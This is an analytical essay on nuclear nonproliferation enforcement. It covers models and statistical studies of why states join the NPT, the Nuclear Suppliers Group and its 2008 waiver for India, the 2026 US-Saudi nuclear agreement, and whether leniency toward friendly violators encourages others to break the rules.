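| Population well above average | 23% lower |

("Well above average" means one standard deviation above it.)

As the model predicts, states with rivals took longer to join and states with a protector joined sooner. Rich and populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, also took longer to join. The number of countries already in the treaty had no noticeable effect in this version, which counts against the idea that governments signed mainly to conform.

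The Rio Pact is an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members had an American guarantee, so the theory predicts that they would join early, but they joined late. Neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect until Verdier accounted for this exception separately, and he admitted that he had no ready explanation for it.

The result on guarantees can also be read another way. NATO was nineteen years old when the NPT opened for signature, so its protection was not a reward for signing, though allies may have signed for fear of losing it. As with Gibbons's idea of embeddedness, it is hard to tell whether a bargain influenced allies that already shared their protector's preferences.

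Verdier did not test his claim about negotiating costs, because doing so would require comparing many regimes. He offered only illustrations from currency, trade and foreign aid.

### Holdouts that escaped punishment

In Verdier's model the founders punish every state that stays out. They gain nothing from the punishment itself, but the threat of it reduces what they must offer other states to cooperate. Suppose the three states in the example stop believing in a penalty worth 2. Each then wants 2 more to join, and the total the founders must offer rises from 19 to 25. Including State C now adds 13 to that total, more than the 12 its restraint is worth, so the founders would leave it out. Exempting one holdout could therefore make them lose a member they had already won over.

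India, Israel and Pakistan are therefore anomalies, because each spent long periods outside the treaty with little or no punishment. Verdier himself reported that the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions. He attributed the softer American policy towards India and Pakistan to the fall of the shah of Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The model could accommodate these cases if punishing some holdouts did more harm to the punisher's own interests than punishing others. Cutting off Pakistan in the 1980s would have endangered the Afghan resistance, whereas cutting off Libya endangered very little. But this change makes the theory harder to test, because the main evidence that punishing a state would have done such harm may be that nobody punished it.

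Defenders of exceptions could also argue that other governments understand why a holdout escaped punishment. If Libya's leaders knew that Pakistan owed its treatment to the war in Afghanistan, they had no reason to expect the same, and the threat against Libya kept its force. Only states that thought themselves as useful as Pakistan would demand more in return for complying. The statistical tests of whether violations spread are the way to check whether governments draw such careful distinctions.

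Verdier's evidence on punishment is weaker than it first appears. Countries joined the NPT at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, which he blamed on the founders' reduced ability to punish holdouts and detect cheats. But by his own reasoning, founders who find punishment harder should bring in more states, so that they have fewer to punish. He explained the discrepancy by saying that the founders failed to offer larger rewards. That may be true, but it means they did not behave as his model predicts. The founders also may not have caused the faster pace of joining after 1991. South Africa was abandoning apartheid, and Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and begun opening their nuclear facilities to each other.

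### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Verdier treated the founding powers as a single player. This was a reasonable simplification for the two superpowers because they colluded, but any other country that exports reactors or enrichment plants can undercut them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exists largely to prevent such undercutting. It is a club regime, in which a limited membership sets rules that also affect outsiders.

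India's 1974 test drew attention to a gap in the NPT. The treaty requires its members to place safeguards on the nuclear equipment they export, but it does not require a buyer outside the treaty to accept inspections at its other facilities. Such a country could buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one beside it, which the treaty bars its non-nuclear members from doing. In 1975 seven exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under safeguards.

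The exporters soon fell out. The United States, Canada and Australia, which controlled most of the uranium supply, wanted strict rules, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for customers. The Group did not meet for thirteen years, and the trigger list went out of date. The Group began meeting again in the early 1990s, after the Gulf War revealed how much sensitive equipment Iraq had acquired.

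In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to require full-scope safeguards, which means that any buyer other than the five recognised nuclear powers must accept inspections of all its nuclear material, including anything it made itself. Some exporters had already demanded this on their own. The condition shut India, Israel and Pakistan out of most nuclear trade, a real penalty for staying outside the treaty.

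The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its more than forty members can block a change. Its guidelines are political commitments rather than treaty obligations. Each government applies them through its own export laws, and the Group cannot punish a member that ignores them.

### The waiver for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would sell civilian nuclear technology to India, although India still rejected the NPT. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It later offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, which it selected itself, under safeguards.

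The deal would have broken the Group's rule on full-scope safeguards, so the United States asked the other members for an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that wanted conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way on 6 September 2008, after heavy American pressure and a public statement from India's foreign minister reaffirming the moratorium on testing. The waiver lets members supply India's inspected facilities while other Indian facilities remain closed to inspectors. It did not give India a seat in the Group or the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state.

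Defenders of the deal thought that partial inclusion was better than continued exclusion. More than thirty years of restrictions had neither disarmed India nor stopped it from testing again in 1998, and it was not going to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more Indian facilities under inspection. In Verdier's terms, full membership would have required too much of the founders, but they could still secure some restraint. The gain was smaller than the figure of 14 safeguarded reactors suggests, because six were already under safeguards or due to be. The deal added eight and left another eight uninspected.

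Critics predicted several kinds of damage from the U.S.-India nuclear deal. William Potter warned in 2005 that it replaced a general rule against new nuclear arsenals with a distinction between good and bad proliferators, and that other exporters would want exceptions for their own friends. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped write American nonproliferation law, argued that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The political scientist Mario Carranza expected the deal to seriously harm the whole nonproliferation regime.

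Potter's warning about other exporters has held up best, since China later sold Pakistan more reactors without seeking a waiver, possibly to match India's exemption. The evidence for Weiss's argument is ambiguous. SIPRI estimates that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. But Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to about 170 without a waiver, so India might have built most of its new weapons anyway.

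The general collapse that some critics feared has not happened. No state has left the NPT to seek India's terms, and no other holdout has received a waiver. India brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2014 and has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But its protocol is much weaker than the usual one, and its testing moratorium predates the deal, so both are only modest evidence that the deal worked.

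Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal have been disappointed too. By 2025 it had produced no new American reactor in India, partly because Indian law exposed suppliers to liability for accidents. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to NPT members, which took away some of the access India thought it had won.

India applied to join the Group in 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. China insisted that new members belong to the NPT, and several other governments wanted criteria that would apply to any state outside the treaty. The Group has discussed India's application at later meetings but has not admitted India. Because the Group decides by consensus, India could block Pakistan indefinitely if it joined first. The United States won an exemption for India in 2008 but has not been able to secure its membership.

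### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The newest test of supply rules involves two American partners that belong to the NPT and so need no waiver like India's. Both want to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The treaty does not forbid enrichment, but American governments have long tried to stop it from spreading, even to friendly countries. Their main tool is the "123 agreement", named after the section of American law that requires one before major nuclear exports.

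The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement, but Saudi Arabia made no such promise in the thirty-year agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026. According to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026), the two governments will spend two years studying enrichment in the kingdom, and going ahead would need separate American approval. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) adds that the agreement could permit enrichment up to 20 per cent, possibly with American technology. Two letters about how to carry it out remain classified. *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (De Guzman, 2026) notes that the United States was pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium at the same time.

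Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol either. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that the kingdom instead accepted a bilateral safeguards arrangement, which covers only facilities under the American agreement. Inspectors would therefore lack the protocol's wider access if the kingdom built a facility with another supplier or in secret. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the inspection terms satisfactory but acknowledged that the protocol would allow more.

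On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the US-Saudi nuclear deal, which was due to take effect on 14 December. The deal may still stall over the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have normalised relations with Israel. An American official told Al Jazeera that final approval depends on Saudi Arabia joining them (*What happens next as Senate votes not to block US-Saudi nuclear deal?*, 2026, reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post). The agreement's text contains no such condition, and the kingdom has long resisted the idea.

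Supporters of the deal argued that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*. Verdier's model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the founders act together. When they compete, a customer can use one supplier's offer to get more from another in return for its restraint, as happened when the exporters fell out in the 1970s. The supporters' argument is plausible but easy to abuse, since every buyer benefits from mentioning a rival seller.

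Senator Ed Markey, who opposed the deal, warned that Egypt, Turkey, Iran and the Emirates might demand similar terms. The Emirates could base such a demand on their 2009 agreement, which promises them terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. This matters for Verdier's argument because tailored deals save money only if a concession to one state does not have to go to everyone. Verdier recognised this problem in trade, where a government that cuts a tariff for one partner must often extend the cut to others. The clause in the Emirates' agreement creates a similar problem for nuclear supply.

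An American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia could also conflict with the Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines. These generally require a buyer of enrichment technology to have an Additional Protocol in force, with a temporary alternative that the Group designed mainly for Argentina and Brazil. The United States might argue that its bilateral arrangement is an adequate substitute, but it would then have a harder time objecting when China interpreted the rules generously for Pakistan.

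South Koreans have already used the Saudi deal to argue for better terms. South Korea cannot enrich uranium without American consent, whereas Japan does not need case-by-case permission. In July 2026 The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) asked why a close ally with 26 reactors and an Additional Protocol should face tighter limits than Saudi Arabia, which has no protocol. The editorial also claimed that South Korea had always complied with safeguards, overlooking the undeclared experiments that the IAEA investigated in 2004, including one that enriched uranium. By the end of July the government itself wanted the same right to enrich uranium as Saudi Arabia, according to Noude's *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite* (2026).

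South Korea's demand predates the Saudi deal. Its formal talks with the United States began in early June to carry out agreements from an October 2025 summit (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). The Saudi terms gave South Korea a better argument but have not yet brought it a new agreement. In late July its foreign minister was urging faster progress, and the next round of talks had no date (Prokerala, *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio*, 2026). The two governments were still discussing revisions in mid-September (The Korea Times, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*, 2026).

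### Clubs and universal treaties compared

A club can usually act faster than a universal regime, which is open to all states under one published set of rules. Seven exporters responded to India's test within about a year, while states have never amended the NPT. But a small club does not always act quickly. The Suppliers Group was still fairly small during its thirteen idle years, when its members had competing commercial interests. The group has since admitted more suppliers, which has given more governments a veto.

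The treaty has a better claim to legitimacy than the Suppliers Group's rules. Its terms are unequal, but almost every government ratified them, so a member accused of breaking them cannot say it never agreed to them. A country refused supplies under the group's rules may have had no say in them. Many developing countries have complained that exporters use such controls to withhold technology that Article IV of the treaty encourages them to share.

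Leakage, the flow of forbidden goods or technology around the rules, affects supplier clubs and universal treaties differently. A club controls only what its members sell, so it works best when they make nearly all the relevant goods. China did not join the Suppliers Group until 2004, and Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member. The NPT covers far more states, but it cannot bind those that never joined. The Group partly fills that gap by denying those states supplies.

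Exemptions are much easier to grant in a supplier club than under a universal treaty. Recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would take an amendment to the NPT, which any of the five nuclear powers could block. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India about three years after Bush and Singh announced their deal. Exemptions are easier still to grant in a bilateral agreement. The Saudi deal takes effect unless Congress stops it, and opponents would probably need two-thirds of both chambers because the president can veto a resolution of disapproval.

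The United States could get India a waiver from the Suppliers Group without asking the NPT's members to change their definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which may have protected the treaty. But Pakistan, the country with most to fear from a stronger Indian arsenal, had no vote on the waiver. Since 2009 it has used its vote at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, to block negotiations on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan argues that the India deal would leave it at a permanent disadvantage.

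## Whether friendly states are punished less

Critics who accuse the great powers of favouritism usually cite Israel, Pakistan and the waiver for India, while defenders of American policy cite the threats against South Korea. To find out which treatment is typical, one has to compare all the states that sought nuclear weapons, not only these famous cases.

In the statistical study *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow found that governments go easier on some violators. A violator's record of joining nuclear agreements and its votes at the United Nations predict this leniency more reliably than its alliances do.

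### Why a treaty record might matter

Kaplow argued that punishing a state for its nuclear programme also harms the punisher, so a government deciding whether to punish wants to know whether milder pressure would work and how much harm the bomb would do if the programme succeeded. The violator's treaty record gives clues to both. A state that has joined most nuclear agreements will probably respond to diplomacy and, if it did get the bomb, would be less likely to pass on the technology or threaten other countries.

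A government's choices among several agreements of varying strictness reveal more about it than its membership in a single treaty, especially one that almost every state has joined. A state in the NPT can delay its safeguards agreement, accept a light version meant for countries with very little nuclear material, or accept full inspections, and it can accept or refuse the Additional Protocol. Governments have used these options freely. The treaty gives states eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the average delay has been nearly ten years.

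Many legal scholars would predict the opposite of what Kaplow predicted: that the states with the most commitments will face the harshest punishment for building a bomb. They think a state that breaks a promise has behaved worse than one that never promised anything.

### Scores, sanctions and attacks

To measure support for nonproliferation, Kaplow gave each state a yearly score based on its membership of 22 nuclear agreements. The method resembles the one political scientists use to place legislators on a left-right scale based on their votes. It gives more weight to agreements that separate supporters from sceptics well, and the NPT was only about average at this. It also accounts for how many agreements a state could have joined. Costa Rica in 1960 and India in 2000 had both joined none, but only one had been open to Costa Rica, while India had turned down seven.

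The score measures formal commitments, which are an imperfect guide to what a government wants. The United States fell from 27th in 1990 to 111th in 2010, mainly because other countries kept joining agreements while its score hardly changed.

Kaplow paired every possible punisher with every state that had a nuclear weapons programme or nuclear weapons, for each year from 1957 to 2001. Pakistan in 1985, for example, appears once with the United States as the possible punisher and once with Sweden. This produced 30,652 observations for sanctions and 29,493 for attacks. He counted sanctions, imposed or threatened, that were meant to deny the target strategic materials. Leaving out the threats would have hidden cases in which the target gave way before any sanctions began. He also counted attacks on nuclear facilities that a government carried out or seriously considered.

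The table converts results into odds for the two models that use the target's score. A figure below 1 means that punishment was less likely, holding constant other circumstances, such as the balance of power, any armed conflict between the two states and how far the programme had advanced.

| Circumstance of the target | Odds of sanctions multiplied by | Odds of a considered attack multiplied by |
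|---|---|---|
| Score one point higher | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| UN voting one point closer to the punisher's | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Alliance with a nuclear-armed state | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Membership of the NPT | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Border with the punisher | 3.6 | 16 |

(The voting scale runs from −1 to 1, so one point is half its length.)

For most pairs of states, punishment over a nuclear programme was never likely. Sanctions appear in about 0.6 per cent of the observations and considered attacks in 0.1 per cent. Kaplow therefore also calculated the effects for higher-risk pairs, those to which his model gave more than a 1 per cent chance of punishment. Among these, moving from a treaty-record score one standard deviation below average to one standard deviation above cut the chance of sanctions by about 9 percentage points and the chance of a considered attack by about 10. Combined with the odds in the table,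 this implies that each chance fell from roughly 11 or 12 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Kaplow also tested whether the score helps predict sanctions in data the model had not seen. When the model with the score predicted sanctions, it was right 63 per cent of the time, about 13 percentage points better than a model without treaty information. Adding NPT membership alone made the predictions slightly worse.

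### Shared interests and formal alliances

The most direct evidence of favouritism is Kaplow's finding that governments were less likely to sanction or consider attacking states whose foreign policy, measured by UN voting, resembled their own. This held even after accounting for treaty records. Governments were also less likely to sanction states with a similar treaty record.

The evidence on alliances is weaker. Having a nuclear-armed ally made a statistically significant difference in only two of Kaplow's eight models, the two shown in the table. In one of the other six, the estimated effect was small and opposite to what was expected.

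Kaplow's alliance measure is a poor test of whether the United States spares its allies, because it records whether the target had any nuclear-armed ally, even if that ally was not the state deciding whether to punish it. North Korea counts as protected because of its alliances with the Soviet Union and China, and if those alliances deterred an American attack, they did so by making an attack dangerous. Israel, the usual example of a favoured friend, has never had a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so UN voting probably captures that friendship better than a list of alliances.

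The data also cover every government that might have punished a violator, and most of these were not great powers. Coe and Vaynman's data on the superpowers' reactions are more direct evidence of how the great powers behaved, but Coe and Vaynman designed them to test for collusion rather than favouritism.

A government may be lenient towards like-minded states because it considers them less dangerous. An Israeli bomb threatens the United States much less than an Iranian one would, so an American government that cared only about its own safety would still treat the two differently. That calculation leaves out the danger to Iran, and other states can see favouritism in a choice that the American government considers prudent. Kaplow's figures are compatible with both explanations.

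Some of the leniency may also be an illusion, because Kaplow's data would miss many of the private threats that Gibbons thought the United States made against friendly states.

### Breaking the treaty and staying out of it

Among states seeking the bomb, NPT members faced between four and eight times the odds of sanctions that non-members did, depending on the model, even though a good overall record lowered the odds. For considered attacks, the difference between members and non-members was statistically significant in only one of four models. In the sanctions model used for the table, a member would need a score about four points (more than two standard deviations) higher than a non-member's to face the same odds.

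The legal scholars therefore seem to be right about the NPT but wrong about the wider set of agreements. Kaplow suggested that the treaty makes it easier to mobilise other governments against a violator. If so, a government determined to build a bomb may be safer staying out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, than joining and cheating, as Iraq, Libya and North Korea did. Even so, nine states have sought nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. Staying out also has drawbacks, mainly the loss of most nuclear trade.

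Members may also face more punishment because they are easier to catch. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) argues that critics are wrong to judge the NPT and the IAEA by the number of new nuclear states. The treaty and the Agency can find evidence of a violation and give other governments a basis for acting on it.

Their example is North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure but did not sign a safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and could date the separation because some plutonium decays into americium. The samples indicated three operations between 1989 and 1991, and IAEA officials estimated that the country might have 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. North Korea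 refused to let inspectors into two waste sites that could have resolved the discrepancy.

In April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the country to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. The United States considered air strikes, then negotiated the 1994 Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium programme in exchange for energy aid and other benefits. The deal mostly confined inspectors to the frozen sites, and they did not find the uranium enrichment programme that came to light in 2002.

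Inspectors could not have produced a comparable finding about Israel, which has never accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. The treaty exposes its members to evidence that holdouts largely avoid. Kaplow thought secrecy was unlikely to distort his results because states with more commitments are, if anything, more likely to be found out. This greater risk of detection strengthens his finding that a good record brings leniency, because these states were treated more mildly despite it. But it makes the finding about NPT members harder to interpret, because broken promises and better evidence would both lead to more sanctions.

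Detection explains less about enforcement, which Peh and Park themselves described as "selective, political, and context-dependent". An Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors soon confirmed them, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006. Peh and Park blamed the delay on obstruction and geopolitics.

Syria and Egypt make a closer comparison. In 2007 and 2008 the inspectors' own samples revealed unexplained uranium at a bombed site in Syria and particles of highly enriched uranium at an Egyptian nuclear centre. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 but did not report Egypt, either for the particles or for its earlier undeclared experiments. Again, favouritism may not explain the difference, since Syria was suspected of hiding a whole reactor, while a few particles can come from contaminated equipment.

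### How much weight the numbers can bear

Kaplow's sample is large but contains few punishments. The percentages above amount to fewer than 200 observations with sanctions and about 30 with considered attacks. Only 12 observations include an attack that took place, and when he counted only these as attacks, none of the results about treaty records or preferences was significant. The findings about military force therefore concern the willingness to consider an attack, which is easier to misjudge from the historical record than whether an attack took place.

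Some of the observations also come from the same event, so a model that counts each punisher separately can make one international reaction look like a general pattern. Kaplow was surprised to find that democracies were especially likely to sanction one another. That result depended on the sanctions several democracies threatened or imposed on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, and it disappeared when he left those two countries out.

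Kaplow's list of weapons programmes includes what historians have learned since. Governments may not have known about some of these programmes at the time, so some apparent leniency could be ignorance. He reran the analysis using only programmes that had lasted at least one, two or five years, which foreign intelligence services were more likely to have noticed, and the results held.

The data end in 2001, before the Iraq war, the waiver for India, and the attacks on Iran. India is also an awkward case for Kaplow's theory. Only four states had lower scores in 1990, so the theory would predict harsh treatment, but India was often treated mildly. By 2010 India had overtaken 36 states, which fits the more generous terms it won in 2008, but some of its new commitments were part of that deal and so cannot explain those terms.

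*Enforcement* (Kaplow 2022), a chapter in Kaplow's later book *Signing Away the Bomb*, repeats the central finding that violators face less severe punishment the more agreements they have joined. His evidence supports the claim that leniency follows shared interests and a good record, but it is too limited to show how much protection any particular friendly state can expect.

### The friends that never started

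Comparing how violators were punished leaves out the states that never started a nuclear programme because they feared punishment. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that sanctions have worked mostly by deterring these states. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against nuclear programmes much more credible. After that, a government that relied on the United States for trade, aid or protection had a great deal to lose by starting a programme, while one that relied on it for little could ignore the threat.

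This would explain why sanctions seem to fail. In Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, they succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a programme was under way. In a roundtable on the book, *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compared judging sanctions by these cases to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets. The laws also affect drivers who slow down because they expect a fine, and those drivers never appear in the police records.

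Using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the new laws. The timing of weapons programmes also suggests that the laws had an effect. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile written when he had just finished his doctorate, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple had done so since. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded that the change among dependent states explains why the countries starting programmes more recently have all been "rogue" states outside the American sphere of influence.

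South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions that fit the argument. Both depended heavily on the United States, but they began their programmes before the sanctions laws existed and underestimated the risk. Both gave up their programmes when the threat of sanctions became real.

If Miller is right, a rule can restrain friends more than enemies even if friends that violate it are punished less. The United States has most leverage over the states that need it, so many friends never reach the point at which Kaplow's data would record whether anyone punished them. This supports Gavin's claim that American policy restrained "friend and foe alike", at least for friends too dependent on the United States to risk a quarrel.

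But the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group also date from the 1970s, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of American sanctions. Miller's results held when he controlled for NPT membership. Fuhrmann pointed out that the treaty might have changed the behaviour of governments in general, including those outside it, which would be almost indistinguishable in the data from an effect of the laws.

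Jayita Sarkar raised an objection closer to the question of favouritism. Miller described American policy after China's 1964 test, and again after India's 1974 test, as a turn from selective to universal opposition to new nuclear states. Sarkar thought that this described what American officials wanted better than what they did. Besides the tolerance of Pakistan during the Afghan war, she listed several other exceptions:

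- In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions.
- President Carter used waivers to keep reactor fuel flowing to India after a 1978 law had tightened the conditions for exports.
- During the Iran-Iraq war, American officials ignored the possibility that Iraq's Osirak reactor could help it build a bomb.
- The United States stayed publicly silent after a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean in 1979, which many attributed to South Africa with Israeli help.

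Leniency in these cases depended on what the United States needed at the time, and a state could lose it quickly. Iraq, for example, is on this list but became the main target of enforcement a decade later.

Miller considered rewards less effective than sanctions, citing France and Pakistan, which continued their nuclear programs despite American offers. Andrew Coe replied that both countries expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. By the same reasoning, a friendly state that expects an exemption has little reason to fear American sanctions laws, however much it depends on American aid.

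Enemies, by contrast, may expect punishment even if they comply, a problem Miller discusses in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the think tank CNAS. A threat deters only if the target believes it can avoid the penalty by complying. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions until the United States invaded. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

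The Libyan campaign responded to an uprising, so it was hardly a punishment for past nuclear work. But a government deciding whether to give up its own programme may care more about what happened to Libya's leader than about why it happened. Kaplow's data cannot measure this kind of unequal treatment, because a state leaves his sample once its weapons programme ends.

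## Whether tolerated violations lead others to break the rules

Kaplow (2015) found that the great powers tend to be more forgiving of violators that share their interests or have a good treaty record. How much this harms the nonproliferation regime depends mostly on how other governments respond. The regime could lose many members over a single exemption if those governments start weapons programmes, but the harm may be very small if they have their own reasons to forgo nuclear weapons.

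### One exemption among ten states

Imagine ten states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. State 2 will keep its promise only if all nine others keep theirs. State 3 needs at least eight others to comply, state 4 needs seven, and so on down to state 10, which needs only one. As long as all ten comply, every state's condition is met.

Now suppose the great powers let state 1 have the bomb. The others reconsider in turn:

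| State | Others it requires | Others still complying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | Defects |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | Defects |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Defects |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Defects |

Each state finds one complier too few, and its own defection then disappoints the next. The exemption ends with ten states seeking the bomb.

But suppose that state 3 wants only seven others instead of eight. State 2 still defects, but state 3 keeps its promise because states 4 to 10 make up the seven it wants. State 4 also wants seven and stays, as do all the rest, so only two states defect.

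The same exemption is ruinous in one of these two nearly identical groups and nearly harmless in the other because state 3's demands differ slightly between them. State 3 may never have told anyone what it demands. Judging how dangerous an exemption is therefore requires looking beyond the state that receives it.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed models of this kind to explain riots and other crowd behaviour. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. It compares two crowds of a hundred people that differ only in one member's threshold. In one crowd everybody eventually riots, and in the other only one person does.

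Real governments are less predictable than the states in this model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) returned to Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. In the ten-state example, suppose a coup in state 7 of the safer group brings in a general who wants the bomb whatever anyone else does. States 3 and 4 now count only six other compliers, so both defect, everyone else follows, and the safer group collapses too.

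If the great powers had held state 1 to the rule, the same coup would have led only state 2 to defect. An exemption can therefore do no visible harm for years, yet make a later shock more likely to lead several members to defect.

The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because few governments count how many states comply worldwide. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked states on what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to do the same. Many other states could not have built a bomb anyway. Probably only a small group of members would react to an exemption.

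### What happened when the treaty's record worsened

Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, tested this logic on members of the NPT. He argued that a government can never be sure how many other members are cheating, so it starts with a guess, based largely on how good the inspections are, and revises it depending on whether violations come to light. A newly discovered violation suggests that fewer members are complying than the government had thought and that the treaty is weaker than it had hoped.

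His data cover 1968 to 2010 and leave out the five recognised nuclear powers. He counted any member with a nuclear weapons programme as a violator, whether or not the IAEA's Board ever made a finding against it. He measured the treaty's recent record by the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. He used the change rather than the total because a level of cheating that everyone already expects should not alter anyone's plans.

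Members were more likely to have weapons programmes when the number of violators had been rising over a three-year period. Each additional violator in that trend roughly doubled the odds, and the result held after Kaplow controlled for wealth, recent wars, alliances, nuclear-armed rivals and help with nuclear technology.

Moving from a slightly good record to a slightly bad one added about 25 percentage points to the chance of a weapons programme for a state whose circumstances resembled those of past violators, but made almost no difference for a typical member. This is what one would expect from the ten-state example if most real states demand very little of the others.

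The effect of the treaty's record also depended on inspections. When few members had accepted full safeguards, the record had no detectable effect, but once about a quarter had accepted them, the effect could be large. Kaplow argues that a year without reported violations means little if inspectors could not have found any. Strong inspections seem to have a drawback, since they also make reports of violations more believable. On his figures they were still worth having, because programmes were rarer when more members accepted them.

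The broad history fits his account. Several treaty members sought the bomb in the 1970s, when nobody knew whether the treaty would work. The outlook improved in the early 1990s, when South Africa disarmed and Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes. No state started a new programme in that decade, and 51 states joined the treaty. A Japanese defence study of 1994 and 1995 concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve Japan's interests, and it listed the harm from a breakdown of the regime among the disadvantages.

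### Arms races, secrets and shared causes

One objection is that states react to dangerous neighbours rather than to the treaty's record. If Iran seeks the bomb because Iraq does, the number of violators rises even if neither government considered the NPT. Kaplow checked for this in several ways.

He controlled for whether a state's rival was seeking nuclear weapons or already had them. He also compared members with non-members, which should react to a threatening neighbour in much the same way. Members were about 10 points less likely than non-members to seek the bomb when the record was improving, and more than 25 points more likely when it was getting worse. The result held when he counted only violations outside a state's own region.

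Counting only violations in other regions also removes a possible circularity. As Kaplow describes his measure, it seems to include the state's own programme, so a state that starts one would automatically make the trend look worse in the same year.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Iraq concealed most of its programme until 1991, and other governments cannot have lost faith in the treaty because of something they did not know. Kaplow replied that ignorance should weaken the statistical link, so the true effect may be larger than his estimate. But if programmes rose and fell together even when governments were unaware of one another's activities, they may have had a common cause. Kaplow reran the analysis on the assumption that poorly informed states knew nothing of a programme for its first five years, using three different ways of deciding which states were poorly informed. The results held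 each time, which supports his argument but does not rule out a common cause.

The end of the Cold War is the most likely shared cause. It removed some governments' reasons for wanting a bomb just as the treaty's record was improving. Every member faces nearly the same trend in a given year, so Kaplow's thousands of observations contain at most 43 years' worth of variation in what he wanted to test. Only nine of the states in his data sought nuclear weapons while in the treaty. In a later paper, *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow found that the causes of proliferation have shifted over time, so estimates that depend heavily on the 1970s may be a poor guide to the present.

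### Why the results say little about exemptions

Kaplow's study is the best statistical evidence that violations spread, but it bears only indirectly on whether *tolerated* violations do.

His measure leaves out Israel, India and Pakistan, the most famous exemptions, because they never joined the NPT. The study therefore cannot show whether critics were right about the effects of the waiver for India. Other governments may have cared a great deal about these three arsenals, or they may have thought that a state outside the treaty had not violated it.

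Japanese officials warned the United States in the 1970s that further nuclear tests by India or others, or a Chinese build-up, might lead Japan to seek its own bomb. But Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, two years after India's test. The warning shows that at least one capable member was watching India, which had not joined the treaty. It may also have been meant to secure firmer American protection, since a 1974 Japanese defence memo argued that the United States would offer a stronger guarantee if Japan had the ability to build a bomb.

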